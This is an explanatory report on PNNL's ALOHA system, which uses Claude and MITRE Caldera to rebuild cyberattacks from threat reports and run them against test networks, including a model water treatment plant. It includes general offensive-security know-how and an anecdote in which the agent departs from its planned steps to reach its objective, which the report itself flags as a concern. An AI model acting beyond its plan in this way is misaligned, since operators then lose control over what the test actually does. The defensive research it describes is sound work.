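# PNNL's use of generative AI to reconstruct cyberattacks

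## What PNNL announced and what it means to reconstruct an attack

ALOHA (Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation) is an AI system that rebuilds a cyberattack from a written description, so that defenders can run the attack against their own systems and see whether they would stop it. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, built ALOHA on Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. PNNL announced the work on 8 January 2026 in a news release, *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). According to the release, a team led by data scientist Loc Truong, with cybersecurity researcher Kristopher Willis, uses generative AI (AI that produces text, images or software code) to "reconstruct complex cyberattacks" in minutes instead of weeks, though the one large test in the release took three hours.

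ALOHA's job is closer to repeating an attack, with the system owner's consent and after the owner has added a new defense, than to investigating how the attack happened. "Reconstruct" is an awkward word for this because most readers will picture an investigation. The two jobs need different inputs and prove different things, and press coverage of ALOHA has sometimes confused them.

### Who built it, when, and with what money

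Truong received funding in late 2024 and had an early prototype in early 2025, according to IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries*. The money came from PNNL's Generative AI for Science, Energy, and Security investment, an internal research programme under Nathan Hodas. PNNL's *Generative AI* gives the programme's aim as driving innovation in those three fields. Most of its projects, such as those on enzyme design and soil moisture, are unrelated to hacking. PNNL's project list includes ALOHA under the title "Harnessing Large Language Models for Assistive Cyber Red Teaming".

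"Assistive" fits how Truong presented the work at a closed Department of Homeland Security summit in August 2025. PNNL's *Summit Showcases Partnerships, Tech for Homeland Security* (2025) reports that Truong described a "co-pilot" for human experts that could set up an attack simulation in minutes, but it does not mention the name ALOHA. The big test, on a simulated water treatment plant, took place that same summer and used Claude Sonnet 4, so the results were already some months old when PNNL announced them in January. Besides Truong and Willis, PNNL credits Dalton Arford, Tim Doster, Phillip Huang, Henry Kvinge, Jeff Morrow and Tim Stavenger.

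Anthropic supplied the model, and PNNL supplied the security expertise, the software that turns Claude into an attacker, and the test site. The laboratory runs some of the Control Environment Laboratory Resource (CELR) platforms, on which the US government models critical infrastructure such as water plants. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says that neither side could have done the experiment alone. Anthropic also benefits, because PNNL's researchers put Claude through rigorous testing meant to help prevent misuse. Marina Favaro, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, said in the release that the collaboration feeds into the company's safety processes. Nearly all public information about ALOHA comes from the people who built it or from the company whose model it uses.

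In an earlier, separate project under Arnab Bhattacharya, PNNL researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to generate feasible attacks on systems that combine computers with physical machinery. Like Truong, they complained that skilled people have to draft attack sequences by hand, which is slow and costly. Bhattacharya's software was meant to come up with its own attack scenarios, whereas ALOHA starts from a description that a person gives it.

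### The vocabulary, with a ransomware case

Claude is a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to write and reason in ordinary language and code. It reads and writes in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. An LLM alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone sets it up to take actions through software and use the results to choose its next action. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, returns results and keeps it on task. ALOHA combines Anthropic's model with PNNL's scaffold.

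People usually give the agent a threat report, a written account of an attack or an attacker's methods that someone publishes or shares for defenders. These reports vary widely in detail. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, built a system with a similar purpose to ALOHA's and worked from eleven reports by the Korea Internet & Security Agency. Those reports averaged 41.5 pages and included file paths and the commands the intruders had typed. Many reports are less detailed. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains several of the field's standard resources, complained in *Adversary Emulation Plans* that many reports analyze malicious software or the first break-in, but few explain how attackers link their techniques together afterwards.

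Defenders use MITRE ATT&CK as a common language for describing attackers' behaviour. MITRE started this public catalogue in 2013 and fills it mainly from published threat reports. It sorts behaviour into tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action, a technique as the "how", and a procedure as the specific way a real attacker carried out the technique.

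Ransomware, which criminals use to lock up a victim's files and demand payment, illustrates the difference between a tactic, a technique and a procedure. In SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Truong described a common pattern in which attackers gather huge numbers of files, encrypt them, move them somewhere and delete them. The encryption step falls under the tactic ATT&CK calls Impact, which Palo Alto Networks, a security company, describes as disrupting, corrupting or destroying systems and data. The technique is called Data Encrypted for Impact. The procedure is how a particular gang carried it out, including its own encryption program, how it started that program and the kinds of files it chose to encrypt.

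Two gangs can use the same tactic and technique but different procedures, so a defence that recognises one gang's program may let the other's through. An attacker's mistakes are also part of the procedure. Willis told SIGNAL about a leaked 30- or 40-page manual from the Conti ransomware group that contained wrong commands. Defenders could treat those errors as a signature of that group. Rebuilding an attack takes work because no computer can carry out an instruction as general as "encrypt data for impact". If a threat report gives the technique but not the procedure, somebody has to supply one.

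The ordered steps of an attack form an attack chain, in which later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, an attacker cannot encrypt files it has not yet reached. PNNL gives 100 steps as the size of a complex chain. The word "chain" is a slight simplification. Damodaran and Rowe (2025) point out in *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* that the plans analysts draw of real attacks look more like branching maps. Paths split because an attacker can do two things at once or has an alternative. Where paths meet again, the next step may need both to have succeeded or only one.

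MITRE also maintains Caldera, open-source software for running such chains automatically, step by step, on a test machine. PNNL uses it together with ALOHA. Caldera on its own does not settle what the steps should be. As Choi and colleagues note, it and similar tools execute plans that security experts have written beforehand, and a new threat means new writing. (Caldera has "agents" too, small programs that sit on the target machine and carry out orders. They are not AI agents in the sense used here.)

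Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) gives the example of programmable logic controllers, which energy, water and farming businesses use to control pumps and monitor processes. While an attack on an office network can cause a company to lose data, one that reaches the controllers can stop the pumps. Reconstructing such an attack therefore requires reproducing the controllers accurately as well as the office network. By early 2024, MITRE had released Caldera plug-ins for emulating attacks on OT.

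### What adversary emulation is

Security people call ALOHA's task adversary emulation, but they do not fully agree on what the term means. A Packt textbook chapter, *Creating an adversary emulation plan*, opens by warning that the concept has no clear definition. Choi and colleagues define it strictly, as precisely replicating the TTPs of a particular threat group, following a scenario fixed in advance, to find out whether an organisation's defences detect or block them. Anthropic describes it as "modeling a specific threat actor or a specific attack" to improve defences, which covers a single attack as well as a group. Damodaran and Rowe, who work at MITRE, use a broader definition that includes the actions of "known or potential adversaries".

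This report defines adversary emulation fairly strictly, as carrying out the known behaviour of a particular attacker or attack, with permission, to test defences. "Known" is the most important word because it ties the exercise to a record of something that happened. Testers can copy the behaviour in that record, and others can check the copy against it. A reconstruction's fidelity is how closely it matches the record.

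An emulation can reproduce an attacker's behaviour without copying every keystroke. When MITRE wrote its first model plans, it wanted operators to stick to a group's known behaviour while "having some latitude in actual implementation", and it listed alternative ways of producing the same behaviour. Emulations also vary in scope. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020) has full plans, which follow one named group from break-in to theft, and micro plans, which cover a single compound behaviour that many attackers share, such as clearing a machine's logs.

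### Working out what happened is a different job

LLMs can also do the investigator's job, which researchers call reconstruction as well. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) built a system that analyzes logs, the records that computers and network sensors keep of connections, logins and alerts. There are often too many log entries for an LLM to read straight through. One case had 3,694, and Claude Sonnet 4 could process only 158 at a time. The system therefore runs prepared searches on the logs first, summarizes the results, and gives the model only the summaries relevant to the question.

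The hardest task the researchers gave the system was "deducing the attack path a malicious actor took over a given timeframe". They used logs from a staged attack on a Windows network, with human attackers and defenders. They went through the logs by hand to list the attackers' steps, and two analysts cross-checked the list. The system found 22 of the 26 listed steps over three periods of about five minutes each, and reported no steps that had not happened. Its precision (the share of reported steps that are real) was 100%, and its average recall (the share of real steps that are reported) was 82%.

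These figures are good, but they come from a small trial that covered sixteen minutes of one exercise, and the researchers have not released the data. Four further cases, all using recorded network traffic that had captured malicious software, tested whether the system could answer set questions, such as which machine was infected. Claude Sonnet 4 found every item on the reference list in all four. But the researchers had developed the searches with these types of attack in mind, and they say a new type would need new searches.

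The system of Cadet and colleagues produces an account of what the intruder did, with advice on how to respond, but does not attack anything. ALOHA starts from roughly that kind of account. Any steps the investigators miss will therefore also be missing from an emulation based on their account, unless a person or the AI agent guesses what they were.

In the headlines about PNNL, reconstructing an attack means making it run again. Truong says in the release that a defender receives a text document, and someone has to "re-implement the entire attack". This describes the work more precisely than some news coverage, which has blurred reconstruction with investigation. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* introduces ALOHA by calling reconstruction "a key part of investigating and remediating the threat", by which defenders learn how the intruders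 got in. But in the same article, the process starts with an analyst typing in a description of the attack, including what happened across the organisation's systems, so the investigation has already been done. As a by-product, a re-run may still teach an investigator something, for instance when a step doesn't work as the report describes it.

### Other ways of attacking your own systems

Penetration testing means attacking a system, with permission, to see how secure it is. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) uses the term for anything from a vulnerability scan to an undercover campaign. Penetration testers have more freedom than people emulating a particular attacker. Damodaran and Rowe treat automated penetration testing as standing in for an unknown adversary, who may use any technique that works. Suppose a threat report describes a gang that got in with a stolen password, and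 the tester notices another way in. A penetration tester should use it and report it. Someone emulating the gang should not, because the purpose of that test is to find out whether the defences detect the use of the stolen password.

Open-ended red teaming targets a whole company. The attackers often start from outside by deceiving staff. The defenders do not know that an exercise is under way, so the attackers try to avoid detection, and the exercise tests people's alertness as well as the machines. The term is used loosely, however. A red team may imitate one particular group, which is emulation, and both PNNL's project title and Anthropic's post use "red teaming" for ALOHA. According to the public accounts, ALOHA attacks a test system whose operators know what attack to expect, which is narrower than a campaign against an unsuspecting company.

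Choi and colleagues also list breach-and-attack simulation as a separate method. These products repeatedly run ready-made attack actions from a library to check that an organisation's security tools still react. They are good at catching detection rules that have recently stopped working. They need not follow any one attacker's steps from start to finish, although a product that loads a named group's full sequence is effectively doing emulation.

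### A hypothetical attack

ALOHA can reportedly run imaginary attacks, which fits poorly with all these definitions and makes it unclear whether such a run is still emulation. According to Axios, the analyst may enter either an attack that took place or "a hypothetical attack they want to test". Truong went even further and told IT Brew that ALOHA can simulate anything a person can describe in English.

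An invented attack does not count as emulation on the strict definition, because no particular group carried it out and so there is no known behaviour to copy. Damodaran and Rowe's wider wording seems to include it, since an imaginary attacker is a potential one. But they equate emulating a potential adversary with automated penetration testing, where the attacker is free to try anything viable. An analyst who types out a scenario doesn't give the software that freedom, because the scenario is a script.

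Analysts can't check a hypothetical attack for fidelity, because there are no real attacker's actions to compare it with. They can still measure the execution success rate, which is the share of steps that run successfully on the test system, and check whether the steps match what they typed. The exercise may still be well worth doing. For example, a water utility would be sensible to try out an attack that has so far hit only power companies. It would be fair to call this a "scenario test", but not a "reconstruction".

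The line is less clear in practice, because real emulations contain invented parts. MITRE's early plans relied on public reports that left out how the attackers had linked their techniques, so MITRE filled in the links from general red-teaming experience. The steps in an attack chain can range from documented to inferred to invented, and one chain can contain all three. PNNL's release does not name a real incident or group behind the water plant test, so it is unclear where the test falls in that range.

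### Why the team thinks defenders need this

Truong explains the project by saying, "To really protect against an attack, you need to replicate it." The reasoning is that a threat report describes events on somebody else's network, and reading it can't tell you whether the same attack would work on yours. That depends on your machines, your settings and what your monitoring records. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense presents emulation as a way to answer questions of this kind, such as whether a team collects the right data and runs the right searches on it to detect a given technique. It also warns against relying on fixed indicators, traces such as the digital fingerprint of a known malicious file, because attackers evade them easily. Running the attack tests the defence against the attacker's behaviour. Anthropic adds that by repeating the attack after changing something, defenders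 can see whether the change helped.

The other half of the argument is cost. According to PNNL, rebuilding a sophisticated attack by hand can take weeks and tens of thousands of dollars, as programmers sift through hundreds of tools, and a company that has paid for this work has little reason to give the result away. Willis told IT Brew that "nobody shares TTPs in this industry" because of the expense. That is not literally true, since MITRE and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense publish emulation plans for anyone to use, but such plans are scarce. The Center's library has full plans for eleven groups, while Damodaran and Rowe count more than 150 groups in ATT&CK. Choi and colleagues found that MITRE's public evaluation programme had released 14 executable scenarios in six years. Truong expects small organisations, which can rarely pay to have attacks rebuilt, to gain the most.

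Truong's "need" is probably too strong. A company that installs the vendor's patch for a known flaw has normally blocked attacks through that flaw without replaying one, and plenty of other ordinary security work doesn't require a replay either. Willis counters that a patch can also fail. Willis told SIGNAL that the team next plans to turn evidence of a software flaw into a working test and run it against the patched program to see whether the fix worked.

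## How ALOHA works, as far as it has been made public

PNNL has not released ALOHA, but the laboratory, Anthropic and a few reporters have described how it works. A person types a description of an attack. Claude expands the description into a sequence of steps, and Caldera runs them against a test network. ALOHA checks whether each step had its intended effect and tries another way if it didn't. The person then changes the defences and runs the attack again.

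Caldera could already do a fair amount of this cycle without an LLM, so ALOHA contributes only part of it.

### What Caldera already did

MITRE started developing Caldera in 2015 because live red-team exercises were hard to arrange, according to its *Testing Your Network Defenses by Imitating Malicious Adversaries*. The project is now moving to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source software. The move began on 19 December 2025, according to the foundation's *Caldera Project Incubation Status*. MITRE says in *Ready for the Next 250 Years* (2026) that it will stay involved in development.

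Caldera uses a library of ready-made attack actions called "abilities". Caldera's *Learning the terminology* defines an ability as one implementation of an ATT&CK technique. Each ability contains the instructions for each operating system it supports, any files the action needs, and a pointer to code that reads the result. *CALDERA* (Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, 2022) reports nearly a thousand abilities in the library, and *Bounty Hunter* (2025) reports over 1,700.

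A user groups abilities into a profile that represents what a given attacker can do, then launches the profile against chosen machines. Small Caldera programs on those machines fetch instructions from a central server and send back the results. A module called the planner sets the order in which the abilities run. The default planner runs them in the order the user listed them, according to Caldera's *Basic Usage*.

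Caldera also picks facts out of the results of earlier steps, such as a user name or the location of a file, and uses them to fill in blanks in later steps. A step that needs a password waits until Caldera has one. If Caldera finds several, it prepares a version of the step for each and starts with the one the user has scored as most promising. So MITRE had some reason to write, well before ALOHA, that Caldera "learns as it moves through a system".

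This is a narrow kind of learning. Caldera fills in the blanks of an action that somebody has already written, and if no action in the profile fits the situation, it has nothing else to try. According to Alford and colleagues at MITRE, earlier versions of Caldera could plan towards a goal, but this required a formal statement of what every ability needs and what it changes, and people added abilities faster than MITRE could write those statements. The planners included in 2022 therefore mostly ran everything in the profile, either by fixed priority or one stage of the attack after another. They warned that decoys would easily mislead such a planner. If defenders plant fake passwords, it keeps trying them until none are left, which is a poor imitation of a human attacker. *Bounty Hunter* describes a planner for Caldera that looks ahead and picks actions likely to lead to valuable results later,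 but users have to specify beforehand which results are valuable.

People still had to write the plan. According to PNNL, they also had to enter many parameters by hand, especially when the attackers had customised the attack for one platform, and to fix new errors that came up as they repeatedly ran the attack.

David Hunt, who led Caldera's development, made it sound much easier, saying in MITRE's account that users' skill level "doesn't matter" because "You just set the test up and put it to work." Hunt and PNNL are probably both right, about different parts of the job. A beginner can run a profile that an expert has written, but it is much harder to turn a recent threat report into a profile that works on your own network. Suppose the report describes a gang that searched a file server for payroll records and copied them elsewhere. Someone has to find abilities that do roughly this, write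 any that are missing, enter the details of the test servers and put the steps in order. If the copying fails because the test server runs a different version of Windows, someone has to read the error message and rewrite the step. ALOHA is meant to take over this expert work.

### From a description to a list of steps

The description a user types in can apparently be almost any length. In a demonstration for IT Brew in February 2026, Truong typed one short sentence asking for a single piece of information. Willis told SIGNAL Media that a user could also feed in the entire leaked Conti manual and have ALOHA build all the tactics, techniques and procedures in it.

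Claude then expands the description. Axios reports that it works from "its own knowledge base" and produces "an executable play-by-play". The "knowledge base" could be what Claude learned in training or a store of attack information that PNNL supplied. This stage is the largest change from using Caldera alone, because Caldera cannot act on a sentence saying that the intruders stole some passwords and moved to another machine. Claude can propose a specific way of doing both, though not necessarily the way the real intruders did it.

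Anthropic explains that PNNL's scaffold turns natural-language prompts into complex attack chains partly because the researchers defined some "tools" for Claude in advance. A tool here is a piece of code that Claude can call to perform an action on a computer network, instead of working everything out from scratch. PNNL's experts had therefore done some of the attacker's work before the run began, which makes it hard to say how much of ALOHA's performance comes from Claude. Running the same attack without the prepared tools, or with a different model in the same scaffold, would help answer this, but PNNL hasn't published either comparison.

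PNNL says ALOHA generated a million tokens, or several hundred thousand words of text, while working through a multi-step attack chain in one test. The test started from simple plain-language guidance. The release calls the tokens "outputs", which could be misread as a million separate actions. PNNL hasn't said how much of the text was planning, how much was code and how much came from failed attempts.

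### Running the steps and checking them

According to Axios, Caldera then runs the steps in a contained environment against a test network. Anthropic's account doesn't mention Caldera and describes Claude as acting through the scaffold's tools. When IT Brew watched, ALOHA was connected to a test machine, Claude and Caldera. These accounts are compatible, because a tool may well pass an action on to Caldera. But no public description shows which actions go through Caldera, or whether Claude mostly picks abilities from Caldera's library or writes new ones.

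It is also unclear where an ALOHA attack begins. *Bounty Hunter* criticises Caldera and many similar tools for emulating only what attackers do after breaking in. ALOHA may have its own tools for the break-in, or it may start from a machine the attacker already controls. A company can still learn a lot from a test that starts inside its network, but not whether it would have kept the intruder out.

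The attack steps can damage the test machines. IT Brew reports that ALOHA's agent uploads data, installs software packages and destroys assets. Caldera has two features that can limit or undo the damage. In manual mode, a person can approve or discard each command before it runs. Many abilities also come with an instruction that reverses their effect. Caldera can run these instructions at the end of an operation, in the opposite order to the attack, which helps if the defender wants to start the next run from the same state. PNNL hasn't said whether ALOHA uses either feature, or whether steps that Claude makes up come with a way to undo them.

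While the attack runs, ALOHA evaluates whether each step achieved its intended effect, according to Axios. Checking for error messages is not enough, because a search for payroll records can finish normally and find nothing. Caldera sends back the output of each command, which must then be judged a success or failure. Axios attributes this judgement to "Aloha", which might mean that Claude reads the output, that the scaffold applies fixed rules, or some mixture of the two. In the one case that Anthropic describes, Claude received reports of an unsuccessful attempt and chose what to do about it.

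If ALOHA marks a failed step as a success, the defender may credit the new defence with stopping an attack that had already failed for another reason. If it marks a successful step as a failure, it will repeat work or deviate from the plan. PNNL has published no figures on how often ALOHA makes either mistake.

### When a step fails

Repairing failures is the part of the cycle that Caldera most clearly lacked. Steps fail for ordinary reasons such as a missing file, a typo in a command or a lack of permission. PNNL claims that when an error occurs, ALOHA "automatically generates its own fix".

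Choi and colleagues showed that this kind of repair helps in their own system, which also runs its attacks through Caldera. Their software sorts failures into four types: bad syntax, missing privileges or an earlier step that failed, something absent from the test environment, and running out of time. It then sends the LLM the failed command, the error and a record of earlier attempts, and repeats this up to three times. The share of steps that ran successfully rose by roughly 15 to 17 percentage points with each of the four LLMs they tried. ALOHA may repair errors quite differently, so these results don't measure its performance, but they suggest that PNNL was working on a real weakness.

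The public evidence about ALOHA itself consists of a few anecdotes. The clearest is the IT Brew demonstration, in which Truong asked ALOHA for the network address of a computer. ALOHA's first attempt failed, and it got the address by trying a different method. Any system administrator would have done the same within seconds, and an ordinary Caldera profile would probably have managed it too if it included both methods. The demonstration does show, though only on a very easy problem, that ALOHA can detect a failure and try an alternative without human intervention, which is the behaviour PNNL advertises.

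Anthropic gives a harder example, from one run of the water plant test. The attack had to get past a Windows feature that restricts what programs may do with administrator rights. PNNL's researchers had built a tool for this into the scaffold, but it was unreliable. When it failed in this run, Claude identified another way past the feature and used it, which Anthropic calls "notable resourcefulness". Claude recalled a suitable known method during an attack, as a competent human tester would be expected to do, but did not discover a new weakness in Windows.

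Truong told SIGNAL how ALOHA recovered from a failed step in an attack that turned an ordinary user into a privileged one. The step needed a file that the team had prepared in advance, but a disrupted network connection prevented the download. ALOHA, which has an automatic retry feature, went back to the text description of the attack and kept trying until it reached the objective without the file. Truong said that ALOHA had "done something outside of what we originally planned, but the objective was reached".

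Truong and Anthropic may be describing the same run. SIGNAL reports Truong's story right after Anthropic's and introduces it as the attack "in that simulation", and both stories involve gaining extra privileges. But Anthropic attributes the failure to an unreliable tool, while Truong blames a broken connection. The published accounts don't settle whether this was one event or two, so the number of recoveries on record is either two or three.

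These examples all end in success, as is normal in a news release or an interview, so nobody outside the team knows how often ALOHA gives up, repeats itself or "fixes" a step in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. The same flexibility is also a drawback for emulation. When a defence blocks a step, the defender may want to know that it worked, but an agent that immediately tries another route is testing whether there is any way in. Ideally ALOHA would report both the blocked step and the alternative it found. Its log of commands might make this possible, but PNNL hasn't shown a report from a full run.

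### What the defender gets back

The simplest output of a run is its log. In the IT Brew demonstration, ALOHA's telemetry listed the tools it had used and the commands it was running. A defender could compare this log with the records from the company's own monitoring and look for actions that the monitoring missed.

ALOHA also gives guidance on the best way to protect the systems it attacks, Willis said in PNNL's release. About a month later, Truong wrote to IT Brew that the latest version "adds suggested defenses", so the feature has probably changed over time. According to SIGNAL, Willis also suggested that ALOHA would develop counters for every attack in the Conti manual. None of this advice is public. It could consist of precise changes to a particular machine's settings, which would save a small company real work, or of the general recommendations found in any security handbook.

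Detection rules specify which patterns of activity should set off an alarm in monitoring software. Willis told IT Brew that ALOHA "hooks into" a team's defensive tools, and Truong said that those tools can generate rules to detect the attack ALOHA has crafted. By this description, the company's existing security products generate the rules, and ALOHA only supplies the attack they are based on.

PNNL emphasizes repetition most. After each attack, the defenders strengthen what failed, and ALOHA attacks again. Axios describes an analyst who repeatedly changes the conditions, such as which security products are in place, and replays the attack until satisfied with the outcome. In both accounts, people make the changes. In February 2026, the team was still planning a feature that fixes vulnerabilities automatically.

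PNNL says these repeat attacks hit "the original target system in a siloed, offline environment". This must usually mean a copy or a model, since few companies could take the real system out of service to attack it repeatedly. Axios describes a test network, and the water plant in PNNL's large test was a simulation. A defence that works on the copy will protect the real system only if the copy matches it in the ways that matter to the attack.

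Building a good copy also takes work. PNNL says manual reconstruction is so expensive partly because of the labour of rebuilding "the overall attack environment" along with the attack, but it doesn't say that ALOHA rebuilds the environment. For its own test, PNNL could use a CELR platform it already operated. A small water utility, the kind of user Truong most wants to help, may have no such model and would need one before it could benefit much from "click and go".

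It is unclear what "offline" means here. Claude is a commercial model that customers normally reach over the internet, so a network with no outside connection could not exchange messages with it. PNNL hasn't described how instructions and results travel between Claude and the isolated network, or what stops an attack from travelling the same way. Those details would matter to anyone thinking of installing a tool that deletes files and, as Truong's story shows, sometimes departs from the plan.

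### What PNNL has not published

There appears to be no public technical paper on ALOHA. Besides the points already raised, an outside expert who wanted to check or repeat the work would lack:

- **The code.** Truong told SIGNAL that the team would love to release ALOHA as open source, but Willis was "reluctant to say it will be open source". Federal policy asks agencies to open at least 20% of their new custom code each year. The approval process can be slow, though, and Truong noted that permission sometimes never comes. The team is also exploring commercial routes.
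- **The prompts and the prepared tools.** These include the standing instructions that Claude receives and the full set of actions that PNNL's experts wrote for it. There are good security reasons to hold some of this back.
- **Failure rates.** PNNL has not said how many runs it carried out, how many finished, what share of steps worked at the first attempt or how many retries the others needed.
- **The current model.** The IT Brew demonstration in February 2026 still used Claude Sonnet 4, as the water plant test had, although Anthropic no longer counts it among its frontier models. Truong says the team wants ALOHA to keep up with new models, which could change its behaviour a good deal.
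- **The amount of human guidance.** PNNL says ALOHA automates "almost the entire process using guidance from a human agent".

The most serious gap in the public accounts is probably how much human guidance ALOHA needs, because that determines who can use it. Truong calls ALOHA "click and go", and Willis told IT Brew that it would let "a single IT person" do adversary emulation. But Truong says more carefully in the release that the expert "doesn't need to carry out quite as many operations themselves", which still assumes an expert. Someone has to write the description, prepare the test network, and decide whether the attack that ran was the one they asked for. In the public accounts, the only people operating ALOHA are its developers. PNNL said in January that an important next step was to have people test it on different types of systems, and it has not published results from any outside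 user.

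## The water treatment test and the claim of hours instead of weeks

PNNL's main evidence for ALOHA's speed comes from a model water treatment plant, where ALOHA took three hours to rebuild an attack of more than 100 steps. PNNL estimates that rebuilding such an attack would normally take weeks, but this estimate is less reliable than the three-hour figure.

### What it costs to rebuild an attack by hand

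Someone has to find or write a program for every step and give the test machines the accounts, files and weaknesses that the attack relies on. Fixing mistakes is slow because a wrong setting in step 12 may cause no trouble until step 40, and after correcting it the programmer may have to reset the machines and start again. *Bounty Hunter* adds that manual emulation lacks reproducibility, so a company that wants the same exercise a year later may have to pay for much of the work again.

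PNNL puts the total at weeks of work and tens of thousands of dollars. Truong gave SIGNAL Media a wider range, "a few weeks to months" for a team of experts. Good measurements are hard to find. Choi and colleagues cite eight earlier studies of emulation from threat reports and say that none gives a concrete figure for building an attack by hand. They instead used MITRE's evaluation programme, which published 14 scenarios in six years, or one every 5.1 months. But this is the average time between publications, and building a scenario may take much less time.

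SIGNAL reports that some companies charge tens of thousands of dollars to replicate an attack. IT Brew gives the same range for professional penetration tests and full adversary simulations. Those services normally include planning the exercise, running it and reporting the results, so ALOHA would replace only part of what the customer pays for.

PNNL's figures for time and money are consistent with each other. By this reference's calculation, $20,000 for one specialist working 40-hour weeks is $250 an hour if the job takes two weeks and $125 an hour if it takes four, both believable rates for a consultant. Truong's upper estimate is harder to reconcile with the $20,000 figure. Three experts working full time for two months would put in about 960 hours, which would cost $120,000 at $125 an hour. Either the attacks that take months cost more than PNNL's figure, or the experts spend much of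 those months on other work.

### The Conti playbook

Willis has given one example comparing a person's time with ALOHA's on a publicly available document. In August 2021, a member of the Conti ransomware operation leaked the manuals that Conti gave its affiliates, who carry out attacks with the gang's software. The leaker complained of not being paid, according to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group.

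Willis told SIGNAL that one person took "about 20 to 30 days" to go through the 30- or 40-page playbook, build all the TTPs, and make sure they would work. Willis said ALOHA does this "in a matter of an hour". If the person worked eight hours a day, the job took 160 to 240 hours, and ALOHA was 160 to 240 times as fast.

Willis did not name the person. One candidate is an analyst known as 0xDISREL, who had extracted all the TTPs from the playbooks by October 2021, according to Curated Intelligence's *Community Feature* (2021). The dates would fit. But Curated Intelligence describes an analysis and links to a document, while Willis describes someone who also got the attacks working. If Willis meant 0xDISREL, the 20 to 30 days may have produced something different from what ALOHA produces in an hour.

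The one-hour figure is also hard to interpret. PNNL has published no record of a run on the Conti playbook, and Willis may have been estimating what ALOHA could do. An hour for a whole playbook would be surprisingly quick compared with three hours for the water plant attack. The playbook may yield fewer steps, or Willis may have been counting only the time ALOHA needs to write them, not to run and repair them.

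Conti is also an unusually easy document to work from because it was written to teach other people how to attack. Cisco Talos, whose linguists translated it into English, found the instructions "meticulous and easy to follow" and thought that even amateurs could use them to carry out destructive attacks. Investigators who write a threat report after a break-in have to piece together what the attackers did, and their accounts are rarely as complete. Conti's detail helps a human programmer as well as ALOHA, so it doesn't necessarily inflate the ratio between their times, but neither the 20 to 30 days nor the hour will apply to a vague report.

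Willis saw the playbook's wrong commands as a possible signature of the gang, but SIGNAL attributes some of the errors to the English translation. If a translation program garbled a command, the error reveals nothing about Conti, and an alarm set for it will never go off. Cisco Talos warned that machine translations of the playbook contained garbled passages. Somebody has to check the original, which is mostly in Russian, to tell the translator's errors from the gang's. Willis didn't say whether the hour includes this work.

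### The model water plant

The CELR platforms exist because real infrastructure is "always on", as PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* puts it, which makes it hard to test. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security responsible for protecting such systems, has CELR platforms that combine operational technology with ordinary office computing, as Huddleston (2023) explains in *S9 Presentations*. PNNL has built five of them: a water treatment plant, a wastewater plant, a freight rail yard, a hydroelectric dam and a seaport. CISA has also trained energy companies against simulated attacks at a CELR site in Idaho Falls.

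The water platform in the ALOHA experiment, which PNNL calls a "simulated test", is a physical scale model, not just software. According to PNNL, it has real pumps, valves, tanks and sensors, and programmable logic controllers of the kind an attacker might target. Water flows from a reservoir through treatment to a model water tower. In the treatment stages, air bubbles stand in for ozone, and LEDs for the ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the water. A successful attack can still make a tank overflow, spoil the treatment mixture or leave the operators unaware of what their plant is doing.

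PNNL mostly uses these models to train people. For a typical exercise, staff invent a company, give it an organisational chart and connect real computers in a network (PNNL, 2024). An outside team, for instance from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, scripts a sequence of attacks, and the trainees have to work out what is happening. In one exercise on a water plant, the trainees logged on to find a ransom demand. Attackers who get far enough can raise or lower the water levels, and the trainees may see the green lights that represent the ultraviolet lamps flicker or go out. Humans were still playing the attackers in the summer of the ALOHA test. In August, PNNL (2025) reported an exercise on the seaport model in which its own cyber experts were the adversaries.

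These exercises lend some support to PNNL's estimate of "weeks". The laboratory has worked with people who script attacks against its models by hand, so its staff should have a reasonable idea of how long that takes. Somebody must know roughly how many days each script took, but PNNL has not published those numbers, and Truong's team may have based its estimate on something else.

The platform is a strong point of the test. PNNL's engineers studied industry sites and worked with industry partners to check the models' accuracy, whereas most research on AI and hacking uses ordinary computer networks that don't control physical equipment. Still, the platform is one model of one plant, and CISA counts more than 153,000 public drinking water systems in the United States. An attack that works against PNNL's controllers might need substantial rewriting for a utility with older equipment from another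 manufacturer.

### What happened in the three hours

PNNL's researchers ran the test more than once in the summer of 2025, with ALOHA on Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic.

PNNL has not described the attack's target or how it ended. The only publicly reported steps involve gaining extra privileges on ordinary computers, including the Windows machine where Claude had to find a substitute for an unreliable tool. An attacker usually has to get through such computers before reaching the controllers, so the attack may well have gone on to the pumps and valves. But nobody has reported that ALOHA opened a valve or changed a water level. If the attack stopped at the office network, the plant's physical equipment added little to the realism of the test.

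The published accounts also differ on what took three hours. PNNL writes that "defending against" the attack took that long. Taken literally, this covers the whole cycle of rebuilding the attack, running it, changing the defences and running it again. PNNL's next sentence compares the three hours with the weeks needed "to reconstruct such an attack", which is a smaller job. On this reading, ALOHA did more work than the manual process and was still much faster, although PNNL writes that "most systems" take those weeks, so it isn't certain that the comparison is with people.

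Anthropic writes that ALOHA allowed "attack reconstruction" to finish in three hours instead of multiple weeks. Here, both times are for the same task. The weeks are almost certainly an estimate, since there is no sign that anyone rebuilt the same attack by hand. PNNL presumably timed the three hours, but that figure may be approximate too, since Anthropic calls the whole statement "PNNL's estimate".

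According to SIGNAL, ALOHA "completed attack sequences" of more than 100 steps in three hours, which sounds more like the time needed to run the attack. SIGNAL credits PNNL's article in the next sentence, so the wording is probably a paraphrase of that article, not a separate account from the researchers.

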